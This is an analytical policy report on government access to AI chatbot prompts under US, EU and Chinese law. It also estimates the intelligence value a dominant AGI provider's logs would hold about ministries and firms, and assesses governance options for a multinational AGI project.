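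Chats can reveal more than locations, so the argument for protecting them looks strong. But as of May 2026, no federal court appeared to have decided whether the Fourth Amendment does so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). The panel described by Perkins Coie warned that users may have a weaker claim to protection if their agents and plug-ins pass data to several companies.

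An earlier ruling seems to point the other way, but it is weak evidence about whether the government needs a warrant to obtain prompts, because it concerned legal privilege, which is much easier to lose than constitutional protection. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held that a defendant named Heppner had waived any legal privilege in material he typed into Claude, because he had shared it with Anthropic, a third party. Common Dreams quotes this as a warning to all users.

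The constitutional debate matters little to a foreign ministry, because the Supreme Court decided in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment does not cover searches of a foreigner's property abroad. A federal appeals court held in 2011 that the Stored Communications Act protects foreign customers of American companies, but the act does not stop intelligence agencies from using their own powers.

### Finding the author of a prompt

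Most warrants name an account, but in September 2025 federal agents investigating child exploitation obtained one for an OpenAI user they could not identify. The suspect had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant described the account by that prompt, the answer and an approximate date, and ordered OpenAI to supply the user's name, login history and network addresses. In *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, Abdalla (2026) considers the request suitably narrow and says it helped solve the case.

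Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find one account this way could presumably list every account that had entered a given prompt. OpenAI has denied being able to search large sets of logs, but a distinctive question with an approximate date is easier to find. A government could use the same technique to find everyone who had asked about a leaked document or a planned protest.

Government demands for broad searches of user data can grow quickly. After Google began answering warrants for the identity of every phone near a crime scene, these grew to over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply. OpenAI's policy requires each request to "unambiguously identify" the accounts at issue, which gives the company a reason to refuse broad searches.

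### Intelligence orders

The FBI can send a company a national security letter without a judge's approval. It can also order the company to keep the letter secret, although the company may ask a court to review that order. The FBI can use the letter to get limited information about who owns an account, but not the user's prompts.

A Section 702 directive can cover the prompts themselves. An analyst interested in a foreign energy official could target the email address on the official's ChatGPT account, as they would to collect the official's email. The company would then have to supply the account's stored conversations and might also have to copy new ones as they arrived. Zero data retention would leave few old prompts to collect, but it might not protect new ones, because a directive can require whatever help the collection needs. No published ruling addresses that situation.

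Only an "electronic communication service provider" has to obey a Section 702 directive. The legal definition covers telephone companies, the SCA's two kinds of service, and other communication services that have access to users' messages. Pervaiz (2026), in *The Stored Communications Act at 40*, notes that the SCA's definitions shape both Section 702 and the law on data stored abroad. The argument that makes the police get a warrant therefore also brings the AI provider within reach of Section 702, which requires no warrant for a foreign target.

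The secret surveillance courts have applied the definition to each service separately. In 2022 an unnamed company persuaded the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that one of its services fell outside the definition, according to ZwillGen (2023), and the government lost its appeal in 2023. Under its test, quoted in emptywheel (2023), the appeal court considers the service "and nothing else about the provider". The company apparently accepted directives for another of its services.

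Under that test, a chatbot that stores conversations looks like a remote computing service. A programming interface that stores nothing still processes data for the public, so it probably qualifies too. ChatGPT has offered group chats since November 2025, and a feature that carries messages between people is plainly a communication service. The argument for coverage is weaker for a developer that only licenses its model to a cloud company and never receives the prompts. In that case, the agency would seek the prompts from the cloud company.

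Congress responded to the government's defeat by widening the definition in April 2024. It now covers any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or might, except for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. The Office of the Attorney General (2024) called this a technical amendment, and the Senate Intelligence Committee used similar words in the *Explanatory Statement on the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (Congressional Record, 2024). The Brennan Center argues that the text covers almost any American business, since nearly all provide some service and have a router. It also warns that a firm that can't separate one target's messages from the rest might have to let the NSA use its equipment directly.

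The Justice Department promised to apply the new wording only to the type of company that had won in court. The *New York Times* reported that this was a data centre for cloud computing, but the government has not confirmed it. In May 2024 the Brennan Center and other groups asked the government to confirm the type of company, because nobody can judge the promise without knowing it. If the newspaper was right, the change matters indirectly to AI users, because many AI providers rent their computers and an agency might serve a directive on the data centre's owner. However, encryption could make what the agency obtained useless.

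A Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the definition again, according to the Congressional Research Service. The public record doesn't show whether any AI company has received a directive.

### What companies volunteer

The SCA lets a provider give content to the authorities without any order if the provider believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI asks officers to explain the emergency and why they have no time for legal process. In the second half of 2025, it received ten such requests and disclosed data in response to one. Caution is justified because criminals also make such requests. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who sent urgent requests while posing as police officers.

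Providers also report users on their own initiative. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it might refer a user to the police if its reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Anthropic told the authorities what it was learning while it was still investigating the Chinese hacking campaign that it disclosed that November. The SCA allows a provider to make some disclosures to protect its own rights and property, and this exception probably covers attacks carried out with its models.

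Child safety reports are the largest known flow of AI users' data to the police. Providers must send them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit. OpenAI says its reports may include details of the user and the illegal content, and that the centre forwards them to the police. OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic made 15,079. Although these reports have nothing to do with a ministry's secrets, they show that providers can scan what users send and report selected material at scale. A government that wanted reports on other subjects would therefore mainly need a new law rather than new technology.

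### Purchase and theft

American agencies also buy data that they would otherwise need legal process to obtain, a practice known as the data broker loophole. The SCA generally forbids providers from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it allows them to sell records other than content to private companies, which can then sell those records to agencies. EPIC connects the loophole with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The *New York Times* reported that, in that dispute, the government wanted to use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans.

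Prompts themselves have been for sale. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that browser extensions with about eight million users, including a popular free VPN, were copying conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. The main extension's publisher was affiliated with a data broker. The extensions took the text from the user's browser, so nothing in the AI provider's contract could have prevented the copying. Anyone could have bought the conversations, including a foreign intelligence service using a marketing firm as a front.

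A foreign state without jurisdiction over a provider may prefer to recruit someone who works there. Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015, and American prosecutors said that one had looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts. A jury convicted the other in 2022. An AI company's employees could hand over dissidents' prompts as well as their email addresses and telephone numbers, if they could get past the company's access controls.

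Hacking can sometimes give a government broader access than any legal order would. In 2023 a group linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The FBI confirmed in November 2024 that hackers linked to China had also broken into American telecommunications companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders. When a company builds a system to answer one government's requests, another government can therefore hack it to learn whom the first is watching. An AI provider that built a similar system for delivering prompts would create the same kind of target.

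AI companies' contractors can leak data too. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that intruders had taken the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. The stolen data included no prompts, but it gave the intruders a partial list of who used the service.

### The published counts

Every six months, OpenAI and Anthropic publish the number of government requests they have received. A content request is for prompts, files or answers, usually under a warrant, while a non-content request is for account details.

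| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

In the second half of 2024, OpenAI disclosed data in response to ten of 13 government requests for user content, covering 17 accounts. A year later, it disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 requests, covering 84 accounts. Those 84 were about one account in ten million, given that roughly a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT every week. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the figures for 2026. Content requests grew elevenfold in 18 months, much faster than the number of users, so more investigators have evidently learned that they can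 request this data.

Anthropic reported no government requests for the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and supplied data for both. It also received 20 non-content requests and supplied data for seven. Anthropic promises to challenge or reject requests that are too broad or vague, and to notify users of requests unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. It also encourages agencies to go directly to the customer, which would give a business the chance to object.

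These promises have some substance. OpenAI disclosed nothing in response to 13 of the 75 content requests and nine of the ten emergency requests it received. Anthropic disclosed nothing in response to 13 of the 20 non-content requests it received. But neither company publishes its reasons. Some requests may have been legally defective, and others may have concerned accounts that did not exist or had no remaining data. The totals are also not broken down by country.

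American law lets companies report the number of national security requests they receive only as a range, in one of several formats. A company can publish a combined total every six months in bands of 250. OpenAI uses this format and reported between 0 and 249 requests for the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. A company can also publish an annual total in bands of 100 after a year's delay, as Anthropic does. Anthropic reported 0 to 99 for both 2023 and 2024, so the true number could have risen from none to 99 without changing the published range.

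The government argues that its adversaries could learn from exact figures which services it watches and which are safe to use. This argument is strongest for a small company, where a change from zero to one would reveal a new kind of surveillance, and weaker for one with hundreds of millions of users. Twitter sued in 2014 for the right to publish its own numbers, lost on appeal in 2023 and failed to get a Supreme Court hearing.

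The combined range also does not show which kinds of request were made, because a letter asking for a name counts the same as a directive for years of conversations. Still, at most 249 OpenAI accounts were affected in the second half of 2025, while Section 702 had nearly 350,000 targets over the whole year. Google has reported tens of thousands of accounts in a single half-year for FISA content requests alone. If OpenAI counted correctly, the agencies were not yet using it as heavily as they use the big email companies. The range does not cover requests to Microsoft or Amazon for prompts that their customers send to AI models, or anything the agencies collect without a company's help.

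### American orders and data stored abroad

In 2013 American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails that it stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that an American warrant did not apply to data in Ireland, and won on appeal in 2016. The Supreme Court was considering the case when Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The act requires a provider under American jurisdiction to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. Microsoft then received a new warrant under the act.

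Since then, whether an American court can order a company to hand over data has depended mainly on whether the company controls it. If OpenAI's engineers in San Francisco can retrieve a chat from a server in Frankfurt, an American judge can order the company to do so. Under the CLOUD Act, investigators must still be investigating a crime and need a warrant for content. The act serves criminal investigations, though European critics often cite it as an intelligence law. Intelligence agencies can use Section 702, under which they also obtain data through the company.

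OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish subsidiary. Under its policy, authorities outside Ireland must go through government channels and obtain Irish legal process, though the policy allows exceptions. OpenAI may therefore refuse some requests, but American authorities can still reach the data if the parent company controls it. An American order could then conflict with Article 48 of the EU's data protection regulation, which recognises a foreign court's demand for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, though the regulation may allow the transfer on other grounds. OpenAI could ask the American judge to weigh European law, but the judge might still enforce the order.

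Cloud companies do not claim that storing data in Europe solves the problem. In June 2025 a French senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. Carniaux said he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened.

The CLOUD Act also lets allied governments that have an agreement with the United States send orders directly to American companies. Britain and Australia have such agreements, but the EU does not. British authorities may not use theirs to target Americans or anyone in the United States. By October 2024 they had made more than 20,000 requests, while American authorities had made 63 in the other direction. British investigators who suspected a serious crime might therefore also be able to obtain a French firm's prompts from an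 American provider.

### China's intelligence law and DeepSeek

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the usual reason for distrusting Chinese AI services. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence bodies request that help. The law does not mention judges or probable cause, and a company that received a request could not tell its users.

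Lawyers disagree about how much China's National Intelligence Law requires. In a 2018 declaration that Huawei submitted to American regulators, two partners at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued that the law did not let the authorities order equipment makers to plant back doors and did not bind Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. Jeremy Daum of Yale's China centre wrote in 2024 that foreigners read too much into Article 7, which states a general duty and leaves the details to other laws. China's cybersecurity and data security laws contain more specific duties to help the police and state security agencies.

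Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, thinks the wording of Article 7 matters much less than the political system. He says a Chinese company has no independent court in which to resist the Communist Party, whatever the article means. Daum's reading is probably closer to the text, but Clarke's objection is more relevant for predicting what a company would do. American companies have occasionally won against their own government in a secret court, but no comparable Chinese case is known.

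The dispute about foreign subsidiaries would matter for a Chinese company that ran its models in Europe, but it hardly matters for DeepSeek's own chatbot, because the company keeps that data in China. Under its privacy policy of February 2025, DeepSeek could share information with public authorities to comply with the law or with government requests. American providers' policies contain similar clauses, so the important difference is who makes the requests and whether anyone can refuse them.

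There is little evidence that Beijing has obtained DeepSeek users' prompts. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company was sharing user information with China's surveillance apparatus, but published no supporting evidence. China's foreign ministry says the government has never required companies to collect or store data illegally, which does not rule out frequent legal requests. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, DeepSeek does not publish counts of government requests for user data, so outsiders cannot give even a range for how many it receives.

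### Providers as government contractors

AI companies now sell to agencies that might demand their users' data. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Legis1, which summarises research for Congress. The contracts pay for the use of AI models and do not give the Pentagon the right to read other customers' prompts. But a company with such a customer may be slower to contest that customer's orders for user data, and quicker to help it informally.

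Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, alleged in court papers that the NSA had withheld contracts from Qwest after it refused to join a surveillance programme in early 2001. He made the allegation while defending himself against insider trading charges, of which a jury convicted him, and nobody has confirmed the allegation.

Anthropic's case is better documented. Among other things, the company wanted to keep the Pentagon from using its models for mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and in March the Pentagon labelled it a "supply-chain risk". In June the government banned all foreign nationals from using two of its models, and Anthropic suspended access to both, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).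 A provider that watched these events might hesitate to fight a secret directive, even if it would probably win.

Pfefferkorn notes that downloads of Claude surged after Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon, which suggests that some customers also reward companies that resist the government. Those customers had read about the dispute in the news, but a company that contests a Section 702 directive normally cannot say so, and the company that won such a challenge in 2022 is still anonymous.

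OpenAI described the terms of its Pentagon contract in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships*, published on 8 July 2026. The contract prohibits using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. The company drew up a new set of principles with help from David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's national security division. It also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, and argues that companies should not settle such questions alone.

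The ban on domestic surveillance gives foreign customers little protection. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, argues that such assurances depend on what counts as mass domestic surveillance. According to an extract on beSpacific, the government excludes both purchased data and foreign intelligence programmes from that definition. An agency could therefore use OpenAI's models to analyse a foreign ministry's email without violating the ban. The three restrictions also apply only to how agencies use the models, so they do not limit what agencies may demand from OpenAI's own records.

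OpenAI has arranged special access to its cyber-defence tools for Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and EU institutions. These partnerships may help the governments protect their networks. They also give OpenAI closer contact with security agencies in countries whose ministries and companies use its products. Any prompts those agencies send to OpenAI's own servers would be subject to American orders.

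## What a dominant AGI provider would learn about states and firms

No provider yet dominates AGI the way SWIFT dominates payment messages, so any account of what a dominant provider would learn is a forecast. Suppose one American company runs a model that does most office work at least as well as skilled staff. Suppose also that ministries and large firms in most countries use it for nearly everything they write, calculate or program, and that their prompts reach the company in readable form. The table compares what this company could see with what the two older kinds of hub can see.

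| | SWIFT | Internet companies | Dominant AGI provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator can see | Payments: names, sums, dates, banks | Messages, files, photographs, logins | Questions, drafts, code, attached files, rejected options |
| How early | After somebody has decided to pay | Once people write to each other about a plan | While one person is still working out what to do |
| How completely | Nearly all large banks, but only a few facts about each payment | Whatever people write or store there without encrypting it themselves | Only the work that users give the model |
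| About whom | Payers, recipients and their banks | Account holders and everyone who writes to them | Users, their employers and anyone their files describe |
| Main gap | The reason for the payment | Conversations held elsewhere | Whether the user meant it, and what happened next |

The biggest difference is that prompts could reveal plans earlier than emails or payments do. A payment to a shipyard shows that a navy has bought something. Emails between the navy and the shipyard might show them negotiating some months before. A staff officer's prompts comparing frigates with submarines could date from a year before those emails, when the navy had not yet written to any shipyard.

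The provider's information would also be less complete than payment records. A bank has to fill in a payment message correctly for the money to arrive, but users can lie to a model or leave out the meeting where the matter was settled. Farrell and Newman argue that access to a hub helps a state understand its adversaries' intentions and tactics, and so helps it negotiate. Payment records support this claim only indirectly, because an analyst has to infer the intention from the spending, whereas a prompt may state it outright.

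### What the prompts would expose

In December 2025, Donald Trump spent hours in the Oval Office asking xAI's chatbot Grok questions, according to a passage from *Time* quoted in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard 2026). He asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. The next month, he ordered the mission that seized Maduro. A foreign intelligence service that could read xAI's logs would have known some weeks in advance that Trump was considering a capture.

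The notice would have been worth less than it sounds, because the United States was already striking Venezuelan boats and had publicly offered $50 million for information leading to Maduro's arrest, and because a question to a chatbot is not an order. The story also relies on officials' memories. Still, two senior House Democrats took it seriously enough to ask the White House for a briefing on data access and cybersecurity safeguards for its chatbots (Wilkinson, 2026, *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*).

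A state's queries could reveal its negotiating limits just as plainly. A fisheries ministry preparing for talks with Norway might write, "List the concessions we could offer, starting with the least damaging, and stop before the one that would lose us the coastal vote." If Norway's negotiators had the answer, they could refuse every offer until the ministry reached the last concession on the list.

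Military and budget planning overlap because military planners have to explain to a treasury what they lack. A planner might write, "Our artillery shells would last 23 days in a war. Write a budget request that gets us to 60 days by 2030." This prompt reveals the size of the stock and the years in which the country could not fight for long. SWIFT's records might show what the country paid for shells, but not how long it expects them to last.

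The provider would learn of software weaknesses before anyone had repaired them. An engineer at an electricity company might write, "This controller crashes when a message has a negative length. Write a patch. Our crews need six weeks to install it." For those six weeks, anyone with the prompt would know the flaw, the equipment and the deadline. A capable model could also search the code the provider had stored for flaws the engineer had not noticed. Code is already a large part of what businesses send. In its estimate of business spending on AI, the investment firm Menlo Ventures (2026) attributes $34.0 billion of the $77.3 billion market for AI applications to coding.

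Research prompts reveal failed experiments, which firms seldom publish. Suppose a battery company writes: "Additives 1 to 12 all failed within 200 charging cycles. Which of the other eight should we test next?" If exactly one of the 20 additives works, a rival testing them in random order would need 10.5 tests on average to find it. A rival that knew which 12 had failed would need 4.5.

Merger plans contain a price and a date, which a bidder could reveal in a query such as "Compare bids of €42 and €47 a share. The chairman won't go higher." A target's board that saw this query would know to reject €42. If the shares now trade at €35, a speculator who saw it would know to buy them. Insider trading laws forbid that purchase in most financial centres, but they would not stop a foreign government from passing the €47 limit to a rival bidder from its own country.

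A single question can reveal a trade secret to the provider. "Why does the coating crack if we hold it at 640 degrees for more than 90 seconds?" contains a temperature and a time that may have taken years to find. The provider also has the answer, which may contain a third number.

### What drafts add to finished documents

Suppose an official asks the model to edit a draft saying that the fisheries ministry would accept a 12 percent cut in its quota if Norway dropped its claim to the northern grounds. A later draft omits the offer, with the comment "Finance agrees, but not before the talks." The ministry then publishes "We cannot accept any cut in our quota." Norway's negotiators may suspect a bluff, but someone who had read the drafts would know it was one. That reader would also know roughly how large a cut the ministry would accept, and that the finance ministry had already agreed to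 it.

People also ask a model to find the weak points in their arguments before an opponent does. The response is a list of weaknesses that no ministry would publish.

The weakness of drafts is that nobody has approved them. The 12 percent might be a junior economist's idea that the minister would have rejected. To judge this, an analyst would need later versions that include senior people's changes. The provider has those versions only if those people also used the model to make the changes.

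Unlike SWIFT or an email company, an AGI provider would also run the model that advises its users. If the ministry follows the model's recommendations nine times in ten, anyone who gives the same model the same documents can predict most of the ministry's decisions, perhaps before it asks for advice. But the decisions on which officials overrule the model may well be the ones that matter most politically.

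Norway might use the same provider. If the ministry would accept a cut of up to 12 percent and Norway would settle for 7, the provider would have both numbers. A government with power over the provider could then tell whichever side it favoured how long to hold out.

### What a known limit is worth

A simple bargaining model shows how much such knowledge could be worth. A health ministry wants a licence for a vaccine that a company has already developed, so granting one more licence costs the company nothing. The licence is worth between $0 and $100 million to the ministry, and the company considers every value in that range equally likely. The company names one price, which the ministry either accepts or rejects.

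If the company asks for *p*, the ministry accepts whenever the licence is worth more than *p* to it, which happens with probability (100 − *p*) / 100. The company therefore expects to receive *p*(100 − *p*) / 100. This is largest at *p* = 50, where it equals 25. At that price, there is no sale half the time, because the licence is worth less than 50 to the ministry. Otherwise the ministry gains 25 on average, so its expected gain overall is 12.5.

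If the company learns the exact value from the ministry's prompts, it can ask for slightly less than that and always make the sale. It then expects to earn 50, while the ministry's expected gain falls from 12.5 to almost nothing. Only half of the company's extra 25 comes at the ministry's expense, and the rest comes from sales that would have failed at a price of 50.

The provider might learn something less exact, such as which half or quarter of the range the value is in. The company would then choose the best price for that part of the range.

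| What the company knows | Company expects | Ministry expects | Chance of no sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the full range | 25.0 | 12.5 | 50 percent |
| Which half | 31.3 | 15.6 | 25 percent |
| Which quarter | 39.1 | 10.2 | 12.5 percent |
| The exact value | 50.0 | 0 | 0 |

A vague leak helps the ministry on average, because a company that knows the value is below 50 cuts its price to 25 and sometimes makes a sale it would otherwise have lost. More precise leaks hurt the ministry. This is a reason to worry more about drafts and cost estimates, which contain exact figures, than about the general topics of the ministry's conversations.

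The result depends on the company making the final offer. If the ministry makes it instead, it can offer almost nothing and the company will accept, so the company gains nothing from reading the prompts. Most real negotiations fall between these extremes. Somebody must also be willing to pass the information from the AI provider to the vaccine company.

### Reasons to expect a smaller gain

Users with the most valuable secrets may avoid a dominant provider. On 26 October 2026, the Swedish government stopped its employees from using the browser versions of ChatGPT and Claude over concerns about how the companies process data, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026). The Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес's *Небезпечний ШІ* (2026) adds that the decision followed an audit that found "problematic" use at a Swedish transport agency, and that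 the tax agency has restrictions too. Swedish officials can still use Microsoft's Copilot under a special agreement, and a few can use ChatGPT and Claude through a separate platform. The ban may keep drafts out of badly chosen personal accounts, but it steers officials towards Microsoft, which has to obey the same American orders as the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude.

Abstaining would also become a greater disadvantage as the models improved. "Feed it enough, it knows too much," a specialist told Fortune (2026), but a model that gets too little information isn't useful. A defence ministry that kept its war plans away from an AGI might have worse plans than its rivals. Governments would probably withhold a small core of secrets and use the model heavily for budgets, purchasing and trade, so the provider could still read a great deal.

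Other users would lie. Suppose the vaccine licence is worth 80 to the health ministry, but the ministry plants drafts that value it at 40. A company that trusts the drafts will ask for about 40, so the ministry gains 40. If the company had read nothing and asked for 50, the ministry would have gained 30. After being deceived a few times, companies would discount everything they read. But the ministry would find it hard to keep up the deception while doing its real work with the same provider.

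The volume of traffic now protects users because even accurate software raises more false alarms than analysts can check. An AGI would weaken this protection, since it could read each suspicious conversation as carefully as an experienced analyst. But it could not recover discussions that never entered the network, such as a decision two ministers made over dinner.

Customers might also leave if they found out that the provider was spying on them. Suppose a provider has sales of $100 billion a year, and exposure would cost it a fifth of them for five years, or $100 billion. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent a year, spying costs the company an expected $5 billion a year. Stolen formulas and merger plans would have to earn more than that, plus any expected fines. This gives a company a strong reason not to spy for its own benefit, but it restrains a government much less, because the government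 can order the company to help and leave it with the losses. Fewer customers might leave than this example assumes, since most stayed with the American internet companies after Snowden's disclosures, and customers of a dominant AGI provider would have fewer alternatives.

Competition would divide the evidence among providers. Suppose a plan can be worked out only from three separate prompts, and each has a 55 percent chance of going to the leading provider. That provider will get all three 17 percent of the time (0.55³). But if any one of the three would reveal the plan, the provider will get at least one 91 percent of the time (1 − 0.45³). Dividing work among providers therefore helps protect secrets that must be pieced together from several prompts, but does little to protect a plan contained in a single draft.

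An AGI might also learn a lot without seeing any prompts. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a company that deduced the rhythms of a city's infrastructure without getting the city's dataset. A model that could read every tender, job advertisement, speech and satellite image might narrow the value of the vaccine licence to the right quarter of the range. The company would then expect 39.1 before reading any prompts, and the prompts would add 10.9 instead of 25. Hub surveillance would then matter less, but the ministry would be hardly any safer, because it would be partly exposed even if it never used the model.

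The strength of these objections depends on how AI develops. As models improve, states and firms lose more by not using them, and the provider can analyze their queries more easily, but public data also becomes more revealing. Competition among providers depends more on the market than on how good the models are.

### The assumptions against the present market

The case for a large intelligence gain depends on the assumptions that one provider handles most of the traffic, that its users rely on it deeply, and that it can read their prompts. Most AI services process prompts in readable form today, but the other two assumptions are only partly true.

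No company has most of the traffic by every measure. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated each provider's share of business spending on model APIs. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) used records from the payments company Ramp to count the American businesses that paid each provider in October. In *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, Marshall (2026) reported an August survey in which 162 enterprises named their main platform for building agents.

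| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending through programming interfaces (Menlo Ventures) | 55 percent | 31 percent | 9 percent |
| Businesses that pay the provider (Kharazian) | 44.8 percent | 40.6 percent | Not given |
| Main agent platform (Marshall) | 11 percent | 33 percent | 24 percent |

Anthropic leads on the first two measures and trails on the last. Its share of spending rose from 40 to 55 percent in a year, but the market has changed leaders before, so this may not be the start of a monopoly. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, grew from about 4 to 6.3 percent of Ramp's businesses in one month.

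Many businesses use more than one AI provider. According to Ramp, 56.8 percent of businesses paid for AI. The shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI, 44.8 and 40.6 percent, add up to 85.4 percent, so at least 28.6 percent of businesses, or about half of those that paid for AI, must have paid both. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore each see only part of what many of their customers do.

This division limits a company more than a government. The three providers in Menlo Ventures' estimate are all American and together take 95 percent of the spending. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States or China. PRISM drew on nine companies, so American agencies know how to combine records from several firms. For learning what a foreign ministry is planning, the assumption of one provider can be weakened to one government with power over the main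 providers, which is much closer to the truth today.

A small share of firms relies deeply on AI. Kharazian reports that 1 percent of businesses bring in 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers. These are mostly technology, finance and technical firms backed by venture capital. The median firm in the top 1 percent spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median firm overall spends $16.32, which buys something closer to an occasional assistant. Engineering teams account for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. A provider today would therefore learn far more about a start-up's software than about an ordinary manufacturer's negotiations.

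Agents may be spreading this kind of reliance. Menlo Ventures reports that they now account for 80 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and that their traffic has grown 37-fold since it overtook human traffic in February. OpenRouter's customers are developers, who have probably adopted agents earlier than everyone else.

Sweden restricts its officials' use of AI, while Britain has signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to improve its public services. Privacy International complains that outsiders know little about how such systems store and process data about civil servants and residents. In the United States, the Treasury and the health department are among the agencies using Grok, according to Wilkinson. The argument depends most on how much sensitive work officials give to outside models. These examples don't show that, and it is the information governments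 are least likely to publish.

A secret order to copy prompts would also give users no reason to reduce their reliance on the provider, because they wouldn't know about it. By contrast, when the American government made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026, the loss of access prompted calls in Britain for less dependence on American technology, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*.

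### If several governments owned the provider

Some researchers want governments to develop AGI together, so that no company or country controls it alone. The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty, which its author describes as tentative. Its model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organisation founded in 1964. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to develop the AGI.

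Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project without its permission. Other countries that accepted the same limit could buy access to the project's models. Heath would call this herding, because the treaty would drive users towards one network by law. A joint project could therefore come closer to the "one provider" assumption than the present market does.

The draft treaty has no clause on users' prompts. The accompanying note does propose protecting the model by encrypting its parameters and dividing them among the founders, if that proved technically possible. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. These measures would make it harder for the United States to seize the AGI, but they would do little to protect drafts that a ministry had entered as prompts, because shutting down the data centres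 would not recover logs that had already been copied.

By default, the logs would probably stay with the contractor that ran the computers, half of which would be on American soil. The voting rules would offer other countries little protection. The treaty requires a two-thirds majority for "major decisions", such as when to deploy a model, but does not list access to user data among them. Decisions about access would therefore need only a simple majority, and the United States would have 52 percent of the votes. Forethought intends this division of power. Its overview of the project says other countries should influence relatively few decisions while the United States runs the project day to day.

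Making access to prompts a major decision would help members less than they might hope. Access would then require agreement from six of the nine founders as well as two-thirds of the votes. Five of the nine already share intercepted communications through the Five Eyes alliance, so they would need only one more founder and some votes from other members. The Netherlands or Japan might be outvoted on access to its own prompts.

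Each member country could store its own logs so that other members would not normally see them, although the prompts would still be readable wherever the model ran. The project could also encrypt the stored logs and divide the key among the founders, as Forethought proposes for the model. Opening the logs would then take a coalition of governments.

Countries that bought access without joining would be the most exposed. They would send the project their prompts but have no seat on its governing board, and every member might want information about them. The draft treaty includes a promise to these countries that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty. Lawyers disagree about whether spying violates sovereignty, so the promise might not cover reading their logs. A country excluded from the project would send no prompts, so it would appear in the logs only when other countries' documents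 mentioned it.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) proposes a technical answer to who controls the logs. In its design, everything derived from a user's prompt stays confidential by default. Before the service can reveal any of it to the provider or anyone else, a separate ledger must record the user, the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. The user can inspect that record. In a joint project, the Dutch government could then see when someone had obtained a Dutch ministry's prompts, and which ones. Secret surveillance orders would be incompatible with such a ledger, so the host state would have to give them up or demand an exception. The design also does not address combining data from several users, which is how an analyst would piece together a ministry's plans.

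Shared ownership alone would not prevent a host state from compelling access. SWIFT, a cooperative run by its member banks, still obeyed American subpoenas. A project owned by governments would have a stronger position, because a treaty could give it legal immunity. American law already protects the archives of international organisations that the president designates, but the president can withdraw that protection, and it might not cover logs that belonged to a private contractor. Member governments would need a treaty that extended immunity to the contractor and its data centres, and a way to detect violations by the host.

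Another option is to build the project without the United States. *Building CERN for AI*, a plan from the European think tank CFG, would give control to European countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) suggests that mid-sized economies pool their computers, talent and data to avoid depending on foreign AI. They would start far behind. The Paris Peace Forum, which published the blueprint, estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and the EU has 5 percent.

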